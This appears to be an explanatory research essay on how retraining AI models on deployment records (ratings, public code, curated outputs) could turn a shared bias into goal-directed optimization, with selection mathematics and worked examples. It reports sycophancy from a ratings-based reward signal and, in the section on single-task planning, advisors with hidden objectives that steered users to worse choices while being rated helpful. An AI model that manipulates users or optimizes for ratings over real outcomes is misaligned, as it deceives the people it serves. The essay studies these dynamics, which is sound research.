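# How training on deployment outcomes could turn shared AI biases into optimization

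## How a deployed model can affect the training of the next one

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do coding agents, which write and change software with little supervision. Companies replace them often. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o within a year of its launch, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). A model's use leaves behind user ratings, logged conversations, and code and prose that end up on the public internet. Developers can use these records to build the next model.

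One argument about the risks of AI begins with the fact that all running copies of a model have the same tendencies. A small bias in one copy is therefore present in every copy, and together they push the world in one direction. This push has no aim by itself, like the steady pull of a car with a misaligned wheel. But if its results help determine what the next model is like, training may start to favour tendencies that bring about certain results. Over several rounds, the models may come to behave as if those results were their aim.

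### Weights, copies and shared biases

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a model as layers of simple, connected processing nodes. The strength of each connection is called a weight. Training adjusts the weights, and the finished set of weights is, for practical purposes, the model.

A model's weights normally stay the same after release. In 2024, some users complained that Anthropic's Claude 3 had got worse since its launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that tens of thousands of identical servers all loaded the same static file, and that the file had not changed (quoted in Willison, 2024). A conversation with one running copy of a model does not change the weights, so the copy learns nothing lasting from it. A product may store notes about a user and show them to the model later, but this changes only the text the model reads.

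Models with identical weights can still give different answers to the same prompt, because at each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) measured how much models' answers vary in their choice of libraries, which are packages of ready-made code. They gave eight models the same short project descriptions and collected 100 responses per description from each model. For a web server project, Claude 3.5 Sonnet used the FastAPI library in 48 responses and the older Flask library in 39, while GPT-4o-mini used Flask in 98.

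So it makes sense to describe a model by its dispositions, which are tendencies to respond in a certain way in certain situations. A shared bias is a disposition that all copies of a model have because they have the same weights. We measure dispositions by how often a response appears, since a model's stated advice is a poor guide to its habits. Twist and colleagues also asked the models to rank programming languages for several projects, and the top recommendation matched the language the model used most often in only 7 of 40 cases.

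Suppose a coding assistant receives requests that either of two libraries, A or B, could serve, and each library is the better fit for half the projects. The assistant uses A in 55% of its responses. One developer could work with it for months without noticing the bias. Over a million such requests, though, about 550,000 projects would start with A, some 50,000 more than their needs justify. If the responses vary independently, the standard deviation of the count is √(1,000,000 × 0.55 × 0.45), or roughly 500, so chance would barely change that figure. The separate preferences of a million human programmers would partly cancel out, but the assistant's copies all share the same preference.

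Real models can have much stronger preferences than this. On 525 programming tasks, each of the eight models that Twist and colleagues tested used between 32 and 39 different libraries in total, and the numerical library NumPy appeared in responses to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solutions don't use it. (The prompts told the models to use some external library, which may inflate the count, but looser wording gave a similar pattern.) Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, gave Anthropic's coding agent 2,430 open-ended requests. The agent chose GitHub Actions in 152 of the 162 cases where they could identify a choice of tool for automated testing and release. They point out that their data cannot separate a tool's quality from its frequency in the training text, so the data can't show whether the agent chose GitHub Actions too often. The right share is seldom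 known in real cases, unlike in the invented one, where it is assumed.

How much agents' library preferences affect real software is also open to dispute. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026) warns that an agent that systematically favours certain libraries embeds them in many codebases at once, which no single developer's decision could do. But *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 code changes proposed by agents and found that only 1.3% added a new dependency, meaning an outside library the project had not used before. The agents also used a fairly diverse set of libraries. Their preferences probably mostly affect new projects, where nobody has chosen libraries yet.

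A deployed model's influence is easiest to count in code, but it isn't limited to code. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, describes Claude's decisions about how to respond as "more like policies than individual choices" because so many people send it similar messages. It adds that nudging people towards Claude's own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

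A bias shared by all copies of one model may not carry over to the next model. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* repeats Ong and Vikati's prompts on newer models. For database work in JavaScript, Claude Fable 5 used a library called Drizzle 13 times and its rival Prisma once, while Claude Opus 4.8, whose training data run to the same month, still used Prisma on some prompts. The share of cases in which the agent wrote its own code instead of using an outside tool rose from 11% with Sonnet 4.5 to 21.4% with Fable 5. Amplifying sells private benchmarks to tool vendors, so it has a reason to make such shifts sound important, but the counts are still informative. They show that dispositions change from one generation (one round of deployment followed by retraining) to the next, but not why. Newer data or a different training method could produce the same shifts without any feedback from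 deployment.

### The stages of training, and where deployment enters

Developers build a model in stages, and records of deployment or model-written text can enter at every one of them.

Pretraining, the first stage of training, takes weeks or months. The model processes billions or trillions of examples, many of them from the internet, and becomes a base model with broad knowledge. Text that earlier models wrote can enter the training data if it is public. Companies rarely disclose which code they train on, but Twist and colleagues cite strong evidence that they rely heavily on archives of GitHub, the main site where programmers publish code. If the 550,000 projects that use library A are on GitHub when the developer next collects data, the next model learns from them. A developer may also have a model rewrite part of the training text to improve its quality, which adds that model's stylistic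 habits to the data without its text first appearing on the internet.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further on examples of good answers. OpenAI describes its examples as ideal responses "written by humans or existing models", so an older model's text can enter the training data directly. If the coding assistant writes the example answers for its successor and nobody corrects the balance, about 55 in 100 of the relevant answers will use A.

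The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, a reward signal gives each response a number called the reward, and the training method adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI combines several reward signals, including ones for whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 added a signal that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. Unlike model-written text, these ratings record how people reacted. If programmers click thumbs-up more often on code that uses A, perhaps only because they already know it, this signal favours A regardless of how often A appears in the examples.

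Before a full release, a company can run an A/B test, in which it gives a small group of users the candidate model and compares the results with those of the current one. OpenAI looks at ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. No weights change during the test, but the company uses these deployment records to help decide which candidate everyone else will get.

A model's release provides material for the next round of training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers commonly gather feedback and usage figures after release and fix problems through further fine-tuning. Because people are involved in this process, feedback can shrink a bias as well as enlarge it. For example, an engineer who notices that the assistant overuses A can remove examples or change a reward signal.

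### Open and closed loops

However often a developer retrains a model, feedback occurs only if the model's outputs affect its later training data. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann et al., 2023), which covers software that makes decisions about people, borrows its terms from the mathematics of dynamical systems. A loop is closed if a system's output returns as an input to some part of it, and open otherwise. For example, a lender that learns about repayment only from the applicants it accepted has closed a loop, because its decisions determine its future data.

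If the coding assistant's developer trains a new model every year on a fixed archive of code that people wrote before the assistant existed, the spread of Library A doesn't affect the next model, and the loop is open. The loop is closed if the developer collects fresh public code each year or trains on users' ratings, because the assistant's effects then help determine its successor. One way to check is to ask whether the next model would be different if the old model were the same but its recommendations had turned out differently in the world. With the fixed archive, the next model would not change.

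This check also clarifies the confusing case where a new model starts from the old one's weights or learns from text the old one wrote inside the company. Either way, the new model can inherit the preference for A, but it gets no information about the effects that preference had outside the company. The loop closes only if that information also enters training, for instance when the developer uses user ratings to choose which of the old model's answers to keep.

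"Feedback" covers several routes even in a closed loop. Pagan and colleagues distinguish five, according to which part of the system a decision affects, and each has a rough counterpart among users of the coding assistant:

- Programmers who dislike A may give up on the assistant, so that later ratings come from those who remain (a sampling loop).
- Others may grow used to A and come to prefer it (an individual loop).
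- Projects that already contain A send the assistant files full of it with the next request (a feature loop).
- A may attract more maintainers, so that code using it works more often (an outcome loop).
- The assistant's code may join the training data (a machine-learning-model loop).

Several of these can happen at once. Some would change what the assistant sees or how well its code works even if nobody retrained it. They affect a later model only through a feedback channel, a route by which something recorded in deployment affects the training or choice of that model.

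### Three claims to test

The argument needs all of the following to hold:

1. A fixed shared bias only pushes. Its effect on the world may be large, but the behaviour would stay the same if the results changed.
2. Feedback into training can turn the push into pursuit: behaviour that changes when its results change, so that it keeps tending towards some outcome.
3. Feedback of this kind exists now, in the training of models that people use.

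If library A develops a serious fault and projects that depend on it begin to fail, an assistant with fixed weights and no news of the fault will still use A in 55 responses out of 100. Its bias pushes projects towards A but does not adjust to the results. This claim applies only to biases that do not respond to their own effects, because a fixed model can also act in ways that do respond. An agent with web access may read about the fault and switch to B, and agents routinely pursue goals that users give them. Training could also have produced weights that already make every copy steer towards some result.

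Work on recommender systems offers a precedent for the step from influencing outcomes to optimizing for them. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes between an algorithm's ability to change its own future inputs, as when the content it displays alters users' tastes, and its incentive to do so. In a toy model of content recommendation, some learning methods improved their scores by shifting the inputs. The methods tested did so only some of the time, which suggests that a feedback loop alone is not enough to produce this behavior and that much depends on how the learning works.

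*Research agenda supervising AIs improving AIs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents a looser version of the argument, in which any mild preference could grow over successive rounds of training. Twist and colleagues also warn of a loop that entrenches the dominant libraries, but they tested each model at only one point in time and did not observe such a loop. Even if a bias did grow, it would take a separate test to show whether it is directed at a goal. A's share could climb from 55% to 70% because assistant-written code fills the training data, and it could keep climbing even if A stopped working.

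The thumbs-up signal in GPT-4o shows that at least one such feedback channel has operated in a very widely used product. It is harder to find out how many others there are and how much they influence the model compared with the rest of training because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, companies publish little about how they develop their most advanced models.

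## When a steady bias counts as pursuing an outcome

We need a test for pursuit before we can say that a fixed shared bias makes an outcome more likely without pursuing it. Engineers, philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several, and we can try three of them on the coding assistant that uses library A in 55% of its responses.

Suppose that 90% of projects still run three months after their launch, whichever library they use. Then A develops a fault, and the figure for projects that use it falls to 45%. What happens to the assistant's habit depends on what its developer does next:

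- **Fixed weights.** The developer changes nothing, and A's share stays at 55%.
- **Copying.** The developer trains the next model on all the code the assistant wrote, working or broken. A's share stays near 55%, or climbs if training exaggerates the more common choice.
- **Retraining on outcomes.** The developer keeps only the code from projects that still run. Out of 1,000 projects, 550 used A and about 248 of those survive, while 450 used B and 405 survive. A therefore makes up 38% of the kept code, and a model that reproduces the mix in its examples will use A 38% of the time.

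If the fault had been in B, retraining on outcomes would have raised A's share to 71%. Fixed weights and copying would have given the same result as before.

### Correction towards a goal

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) proposed an early test in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*. It considers only an object's inputs and outputs, so it can cover both animals and machines. Under their test, behaviour is purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object stands in some definite relation to another object or event. A clock fails because, although people design it for a purpose, its hands don't move towards a final condition. A gun also fails, since someone can just as well fire it at random, but a torpedo that homes in on its target passes.

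"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" concedes that its definition of purposeful behaviour, as behaviour that "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, is vague. Its notion of feedback is firmer. In negative feedback, an object uses signals from the goal to detect how far off it is and correct itself. The paper holds that all purposeful behaviour needs such signals at some point, even when the movement is too fast to correct along the way, as when a snake strikes at a frog. Positive feedback, as in an amplifier that returns part of its output to its input, adds to the signal without correcting anything.

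The assistant with fixed weights resembles the clock, at least in its preference for A. Copying resembles the amplifier because the assistant's code comes back as training data and may make A more common, but without any information about whether A works. Retraining on outcomes does supply a correcting signal. Copying and retraining on outcomes are both closed loops in Pagan and colleagues' sense, so finding a closed loop does not settle whether it pursues an outcome.

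Correction can also create new errors. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that follows a moving light, overshoots, turns back too hard and swings wider each time until it misses. They compare it to a patient with a damaged cerebellum who spills a glass of water on the way to his mouth. Slow retraining carries a similar risk. If A's maintainers repair the fault within weeks but the next model learns from the months when A was faulty, that model will still avoid A after the repair. A's share at any one moment would then be a poor guide to what the loop is correcting towards.

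### Traits that exist because of what they did

Retraining carries some dispositions over to the next model and makes others rarer, but no copy of the assistant corrects its own behavior the way a homing torpedo corrects its course. Biological traits persist or become rarer in the same way, and philosophers have worked out a way to talk about purpose in such cases.

Larry Wright proposed in a 1973 article that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions: Consensus Without Unity*, credits the article with reorienting the debate and treats much of the next twenty years' work as refinement of its idea. The philosopher Ruth Millikan made history part of the definition, so that the function of an organ or an instinct is, roughly,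 something its ancestors did that helped the genes behind it to spread.

The psychologist B. F. Skinner extended the idea beyond biology. His *Selection by consequences* (1981; reissued as Skinner, 1984) groups natural selection with the evolution of cultures and with operant conditioning, in which the events that follow a response make it more likely. He thought this kind of causation occurs only in living things "or in machines made by living things", which could include machines trained by reinforcement learning. In *A brief survey of operant behavior*, he wrote that neither natural selection nor conditioning seems to have any place for a prior plan.

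The fixed assistant may use A so often because A was common in its pretraining text, or because code that used A tended to pass the developer's tests during reinforcement learning. In the second case, the preference does exist because of its consequences, but only those within training; what happened to a million real projects played no part. The preference would have the function of passing tests and no function concerning the world's software. Skinner noted that selected behaviour works well only under conditions similar to those that selected it, which fits an assistant that keeps using A after A breaks.

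Copying is a harder case. Buller separates a strong theory of function, which requires selection for the trait, from looser wordings that require only that the trait reproduce earlier items with the same effect. Under copying, the second model uses A partly because the first one filled the training data with A. On the looser wording, the preference seems to have the function of putting A into training data, so it would count as pursuing its own spread merely because it was there to copy. This is too weak a test, because the same procedure copies the 45% of responses that use B just as faithfully, and B would then be pursuing its own spread too. The strong theory avoids this result by requiring that A gained on B, or lost to it, because of something A did. Retraining on outcomes meets that condition.

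### Adapting when actions have different effects

Applying Wright's idea requires knowing how a disposition arose, and outsiders rarely see a company's training records. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a third test. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, but it is not an agent under this definition because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

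Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intended only three times in four and otherwise slips the opposite way. If it sets off to the right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If the experimenter changes the setup so that the cheese is usually on the left, a mouse that has learned of the change sets off to the left. If instead the cheese stays usually on the right but the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips three times in four, it should also set off to the left, in order to slip to the right. A mouse that adapts in both cases is responding to the outcomes of its choices.

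A policy can also change for reasons unrelated to its effects. To rule this out, Kenton and colleagues cut the link between the system's choices and their consequences, then check whether the policy still responds. This test separates copying from retraining on outcomes. Suppose the assistant's output no longer reached the training data and other people filled the data with B. Under copying, the next model would still move towards B, because it follows the data no matter who wrote them. Now suppose that a project's survival no longer depended on its library. Under retraining on outcomes, the choice of library responds to survival only while that choice affects survival, so the developer's filter would keep A and B in their old proportions even if more or fewer projects survived overall.

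The same test can identify which outcome a system is pursuing. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adjusting to the ice, which shows that position mattered to it only as a means. Suppose the developer trains on user ratings instead of project survival. If a fault in A would no longer change the next model once users stopped noticing faults, the loop was pursuing good ratings, and working software was just one way to get them.

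The tests can give different results for a thermostat. It corrects the temperature by negative feedback, so it should pass the 1943 test. But if someone swaps the heater for a cooler, the thermostat will still switch the cooler on when the room is cold. Kenton and colleagues therefore don't count the thermostat alone as an agent. They do count it together with the process that created it, because designers who knew about the cooler would have built something else. Likewise, they count the reinforcement learning training process as an agent, but generally not the finished policy, because it no longer changes.

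Their definition fits retraining better than their proof does. The proof, which shows that their method correctly identifies agents, assumes that any agent present makes the best possible response to every change. When A has become half as reliable as B, going from 55% to 38% is a response in the right direction but hardly the best one. It still counts as pursuit, which doesn't require the best response.

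### What does the pursuing

The copy that suggested library A to a programmer in March gets no feedback on whether the project was still running in June. If its weights came from retraining on outcomes, earlier results shaped its habit, much as natural selection shaped a newly hatched bird's instincts, but the copy itself does not adapt. A researcher who searched that copy for a plan to keep software running might find none, and would learn little about the retraining loop from the search.

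The adaptation is visible across successive models, as A's share falls from 55% to 38% and then, if the fault persists, to about 23%. The training process produces this change, and it is also where Kenton and colleagues locate the agent in reinforcement learning. But it can respond to events outside the company only if records of those events reach it. It is therefore most accurate to say that the whole loop of deployed copies, feedback channel and training process pursues the outcome.

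The company is a candidate too, because it can respond to bad results by changing the reward signal. It may be unnecessary to choose between the company and the loop. Kenton and colleagues discuss a common reinforcement learning design in which an actor component chooses actions and a critic component estimates the reward each action will bring. The actor follows the critic's estimates, and the critic is optimized only for accuracy. An analyst who models the critic as the sole agent will wrongly conclude that the system has no incentive to influence its surroundings. The two components do have that incentive when modelled together as a single agent.

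A company and its training loop can similarly be described at two levels. The loop may pursue high ratings while the company pursues revenue and a good reputation, and both descriptions can be correct. They predict different results when high ratings stop serving the company's interests, for example if users give high ratings to code that is pleasant to read but breaks a month later. Until someone at the company notices, training will keep pushing new models toward high ratings.

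### Models that plan within a single task

One objection is that a model with fixed weights can already pursue an outcome. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisors about ordinary decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy. Some advisors had a hidden objective to promote an option that was worse for the user. These advisors moved preferences towards inferior options by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones, and most participants still called them helpful. The advisors needed no retraining on the results to do this.

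The objection is right about single tasks. A coding agent that switches to B because its tests failed with A is responding to negative feedback. It may well pass the causal test too, since it would choose differently if it could observe that its choices had different effects. (Kenton and colleagues say only that a finished policy "in general" won't be an agent.) But the correction ends with the task, so the next user gets a copy that starts from the same 55% preference for A. An assistant can therefore pursue each user's goal within a task while its bias pushes choices toward A across tasks without pursuing any outcome.

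If training had left every copy with the goal of spreading A, the copies would pursue A's spread together without any retraining. The claim that a fixed shared bias only pushes toward an outcome, without pursuing it, covers only biases that don't respond to their own effects, so it is true almost by definition. The interesting question is how many real biases are of that kind. Library preferences probably are, since the mismatch that Twist and colleagues found between models' advice and their choices looks more like habit than strategy. It would be rash to assume the same of biases that affect what a model argues for or how it handles instructions.

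Selection can also produce planning. Natural selection produced cats, and Rosenblueth and colleagues point out that a cat runs towards where the mouse is going to be. Retraining on outcomes could likewise favour models that plan for whatever the training rewards.

### How much a fixed push can do

A fixed bias shared by every copy of an AI can do harm without aiming at anything, just as leaded petrol damaged children's health for decades. A critic could fairly ask why it matters whether the bias counts as pursuing an outcome.

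One study provides some evidence about how large such effects are. For *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans in July 2026 and randomly assigned some of them to talk with an AI assistant about inflation for up to five minutes. The assistant generally recommended cutting back, and its advice changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending. Cutting back may have been good advice for many of these households, but the same advice given to millions of households at once could lower demand across an economy.

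Political opinions seem harder to move. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups in a preregistered eight-week field experiment. The first group used a chatbot modified to argue covertly against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used the unmodified chatbot. The third also used the unmodified chatbot, then had a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

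The large effect of open persuasion fits with other work. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found across 18,978 conversations that AI systems changed minds more reliably than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. Yet *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that there is no evidence of anything similar outside studies. One reason, Velez and colleagues suggest, is that a chatbot cannot force its users to sit through an openly persuasive conversation.

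Their covert chatbot argued against whatever each person already believed, so in an evenly divided population its effects would roughly cancel. A shared bias, however, pushes everyone in the same direction. If it also moved people by 1 point, it would change 10,000 answers among a million users, enough to matter in a close referendum. But the experimenters had deliberately set their chatbot to argue, and an accidental slant might well do less.

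An experiment on one policy can show that weeks of covert argument may barely change people's views, so a large number of conversations doesn't prove a large effect. Such an experiment doesn't test subjects that come up daily, periods of several years, or questions on which people have no opinion to defend. People may also resist an AI less than they resist one another. In *From People to Prompts*, Tomaino and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss questions such as whether morning or evening is better for exercise. A language model wrote every reply, but participants who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

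Choosing a library is even less like making a political argument. The assistant doesn't have to persuade anybody, because the code it writes already uses library A and many users will have no view on which library to use. The fitness-tracker experiment is a closer comparison, though its advisors, unlike a coding assistant with a mild preference, had instructions to mislead.

So a fixed push can be negligible or serious, depending on the decision it affects. The difference between a fixed push and the pursuit of an outcome matters most when somebody tries to fix the problem. A fixed push stays the same while people measure it, and an instruction to compare both libraries before choosing may be enough to remove it. If training rewards an outcome, blocking one way of reaching it leaves the other ways rewarded. Suppose users give higher ratings to code that looks familiar, and the developer bans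 library A as a default. The next round of training on ratings will still favour familiar code, and the new model may settle on another well-known library that nobody has checked.

### Whether developers do the optimizing

Saying that a training loop pursues an outcome does not excuse the company that runs it. Developers choose the reward signal, collect the records and decide what to release, so one could argue that they do all the optimizing and the model is their instrument. The thermostat example partly supports this view, since the adaptation there happens in the design process.

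But developers can set up a loop that pursues something they never wanted. Kenton and colleagues examine a proposal for recommender systems, the software that selects posts or videos for users. The proposal addressed the concern that a recommender rewarded for clicks might push people towards more extreme views to make their clicks easier to predict. It would instead reward the recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user. But if engineers build that model from past click data, as is common, a change in how people react to recommendations changes the predictions, and through them what the system recommends. By the causal test, the recommender is then influencing its users' opinions in a goal-directed way, which the design was meant to prevent.

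It is therefore true that the developers optimize, but this leaves out which outcomes they optimize for. A team can steer the loop towards what it wants if it checks A's share in every new model and finds out why it changed. If the team instead retrains automatically on whatever users rated highly, the ratings determine much of the loop's direction.

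## What repeated retraining does to a disposition

In the coding example, one round of retraining on outcomes cut library A's share from 55% to 38%, while copying left it roughly unchanged. Developers retrain repeatedly, so we also need to know where each process leads after many rounds. Most of the mathematics comes from population genetics, which studies how gene variants spread or die out. Biologists distinguish drift, which is change due to chance in sampling, from selection. For a language model, selection means change that happens because some outputs enter the training data more often than others.

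### Copying without a preference

Suppose a developer trains each model on a random sample of the previous model's outputs, good and bad alike. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, studies this case with a very simple language model, which counts how often each word occurs in a body of text and writes new text with the same frequencies. In each generation, M newly written words replace a fraction α of the public text. If a rare word has share μ and turns up K times in the new text, its next share is

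μ′ = (1 − α)μ + αK/M.

On average K equals Mμ, so the expected next share is exactly μ. The actual share still fluctuates, with variance α²μ(1 − μ)/M, and the new text omits the word with probability (1 − μ)^M. For a word with a 1% share and a sample of 100 words, that probability is 0.99^100, or 37%. If the new text replaces all of the old, a single omission removes the word permanently, because this kind of model never produces a word that is absent from its training text. The expected share stays at 1% only because the few runs in which the word becomes common balance the many in which it disappears.

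Common dispositions drift much less. If the coding assistant's developer copied 10,000 outputs a round, A's share would typically end up about 5 percentage points away from 55% after 95 rounds. With a million outputs a round, it would typically end up about half a point away. Modern language models also assign some probability to almost any text, so a disposition missing from one sample can come back. Drift mainly threatens rare things, such as unusual phrasings or little-used libraries.

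People and software also decide which text to publish, and Riis shows that the result depends on how they decide. His models predict each word from the few words before it, and some look several words ahead before choosing. Under descriptive publication, whatever the models generate becomes public. The public text can then settle only in states where a model with a short memory could reproduce all its patterns, so looking ahead no longer helps. Under normative publication, the rule rewards correctness, quality or novelty. If that standard requires structure that short-range word statistics can't produce, the longer patterns survive.

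Copying all of the assistant's code is descriptive in this sense, and keeping only code that passes its tests is normative. But a normative rule isn't necessarily a good one. Riis notes that a filter for open-ended prose may just reinforce existing social or editorial preferences. Even a good filter removes failed attempts, which a later model might need in order to learn to debug.

Riis illustrated the theory with a model fitted to Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction. Over ten generations of plain copying, rare three-word contexts vanished and the text became more generic. A filter that steered the model away from dead ends delayed this but made the text more repetitive. He does not claim that large language models follow his equations, but training on next-word prediction should still pull any model towards the frequencies in its data, whatever process produced them.

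### Choosing among outputs

The image generator Midjourney shows users four images for each prompt, and they pick one to enlarge. The dataset JourneyDB contains only the enlarged images. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens if a developer repeatedly trains on such picks. The developer trains each new model to imitate the chosen images, without using scores or the rejected images.

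The derivation gives every possible output x a reward r(x), a number for how much users like it, and then goes as follows:

1. The model draws K outputs at random. A user picks one of them, with probabilities proportional to e^r, so better-liked outputs win more often but not always.
2. Let H(x) be K times the average chance that x wins against K − 1 random rivals. If users liked everything equally, each output would win one time in K and H would be 1. It is above 1 for outputs that tend to beat their rivals and below 1 for the rest.
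3. If the model in round t produces x with probability p_t(x), then x makes up a share p_t(x)·H(x) of the picks. A next model that reproduces the picks exactly will have p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)·H(x).
4. As K grows, the average over the rivals becomes predictable, and H(x) approaches e^{r(x)} divided by the current average of e^r.

Each round of retraining multiplies an output's probability by a factor that rises with its reward. These factors compound, so with many candidates per choice, the probability of output x after t rounds, p_t(x), is proportional to p_0(x)·e^{t·r(x)}, where p_0(x) is its initial probability and r(x) is its reward.

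The same formula appears in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train assistants on human preferences. This method looks for a model that earns a high reward without departing too far from the original model, and a regularization parameter β sets the penalty for departing. The best possible solution is proportional to p_0(x)·e^{r(x)/β}, which matches the earlier formula when β = 1/t. Twenty rounds of picking and imitating are therefore equivalent to one run of preference training with β = 0.05, and every further round reduces the original model's influence. Nobody has to intend this, since it is enough that users post the outputs they like and a developer collects the posts for training.

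The proof assumes that each model reproduces its data perfectly and that the rewards never change. Ferbach and colleagues also tried the loop on an image generator trained on small photographs of ten kinds of object. In each round it produced 50,000 images, and a simulated chooser kept 2,500. When the reward was an image classifier's probability that the picture showed an aeroplane, the generator collapsed towards making only aeroplanes within ten rounds.

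The other reward is more worrying because it looks neutral. It was the classifier's confidence in its answer, whatever that answer was. This reward doesn't explicitly favor any kind of object, but the classifier is more confident about some kinds than others, and the mix of objects became increasingly uneven over the rounds. A developer who filters for "clear" or "confident" outputs could similarly select for a subject or style that nobody intended.

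### Where identical copies get their variation

Natural selection needs variation. All copies of a model have the same weights, but their outputs vary, and training keeps or discards individual outputs. Selection can therefore happen without a developer building several different models.

The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, makes this precise. In its basic, single-level form it follows one kind of unit, here the outputs, without sorting them into groups. *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations* writes it in two parts:

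change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) + average of w·Δz.

In biology, z is a trait such as height, w is an individual's number of offspring divided by the population average, and Δz is the difference in the trait between offspring and parent. For the assistant, z is 1 if an output uses library A and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the number of training examples the output contributes, divided by the average. The covariance measures selection and is positive if outputs that use A contribute more examples than others. The last term covers unfaithful transmission, for example when training exaggerates whichever library is more common.

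If A has share p, the covariance is p(1 − p)(w_A − w_B), where w_A and w_B are the average contributions of outputs with and without A. The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of z. It is zero if every output uses A or none does, and largest when half do. In Twist and colleagues' web server task, for example, the same mild selection against Flask would at first change its share about twelve times as fast for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (where Flask's share is 39%) as for GPT-4o-mini (98%).

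We can also treat the reward itself as the trait. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) uses the Price equation to derive a version of R. A. Fisher's 1930 theorem, in which average fitness never falls under faithful transmission and rises as long as fitness varies. Ferbach and colleagues proved the counterpart for retraining, where the average of e^r increases in every round by at least an amount proportional to its variance. The increase stops only when all remaining outputs have the same reward. But the guarantee depends on low mutation rates, and training that reproduces its data inaccurately is a kind of mutation. A trait can therefore decline even while the loop selects for it, if training introduces errors faster than selection removes them.

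The equation describes one round at a time. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) points out that the equation's general form does not contain enough information to follow evolution over several rounds. To do that, we have to assume something about how w behaves in later rounds.

### A 5% advantage over many rounds

Suppose that 1% of a model's outputs show some disposition, such as closing an answer with a compliment, and that the filter that selects training data keeps these outputs 5% more often than the others. Assume also that this advantage is constant across rounds, the sample is large enough to ignore drift, each model reproduces its training data exactly, and the data contain only the selected outputs.

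After one round, the disposition's share is

0.01 × 1.05 / (0.01 × 1.05 + 0.99) = 1.0495%.

The calculation is easier with odds, meaning the share of outputs with the disposition divided by the share without it. The odds start at 1/99, and each round multiplies them by 1.05, so after n rounds they are 1.05^n/99. They reach 1 when n = ln 99 / ln 1.05 ≈ 94.2, so the disposition first appears in more than half of outputs after 95 rounds.

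| Rounds | Share of outputs | Time at five hours a round | Time at two rounds a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6% | 2 days | 5 years |
| 50 | 10.4% | 10 days | 25 years |
| 95 | 51.0% | 20 days | about 47 years |
| 150 | 93.8% | 31 days | 75 years |

The change is hard to notice at first. A tester would need more than 300,000 outputs from each of the two models to distinguish 1% from 1.05% with reasonable confidence. When the share is near 50%, it rises by more than a percentage point every round.

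How far a disposition spreads depends more on the number of retraining rounds than on elapsed time, so a fast loop can do in weeks what would take a slow one decades. But the table gives both loops the same advantage per round, which probably overstates the fast loop's speed, because a five-hour update may change the model only slightly. With an advantage of 0.5% per round instead of 5%, the disposition would need 922 rounds to reach half of outputs. At five hours each, that is about 190 days, still much less than the slow loop's 47 years.

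A disposition also spreads more slowly when users choose among fewer candidates. In the model of Ferbach and colleagues, a 5% advantage in a large pool corresponds to a reward difference of ln 1.05, or about 0.049. If users compare only two outputs at a time, the same difference means that the favoured output wins 51.2% of comparisons. The disposition's advantage is then only about 2.4% per round, which doubles the time needed to about 190 rounds.

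### How reference data hold a disposition in place

Now let the developer fill half of each round's training data with a fixed set of human text in which the disposition appears 1% of the time. The other half consists of selected outputs as before. If p is the current share, the next one is

p′ = 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 1.05p/(1 + 0.05p).

The share stops changing when p′ = p. Multiplying out gives 0.05p² + 0.47475p − 0.005 = 0, whose positive solution is p = 0.01052, so the disposition settles near 1.05%. In each round, selection adds about 0.05 percentage points, and the reference data then remove half of the excess that has built up.

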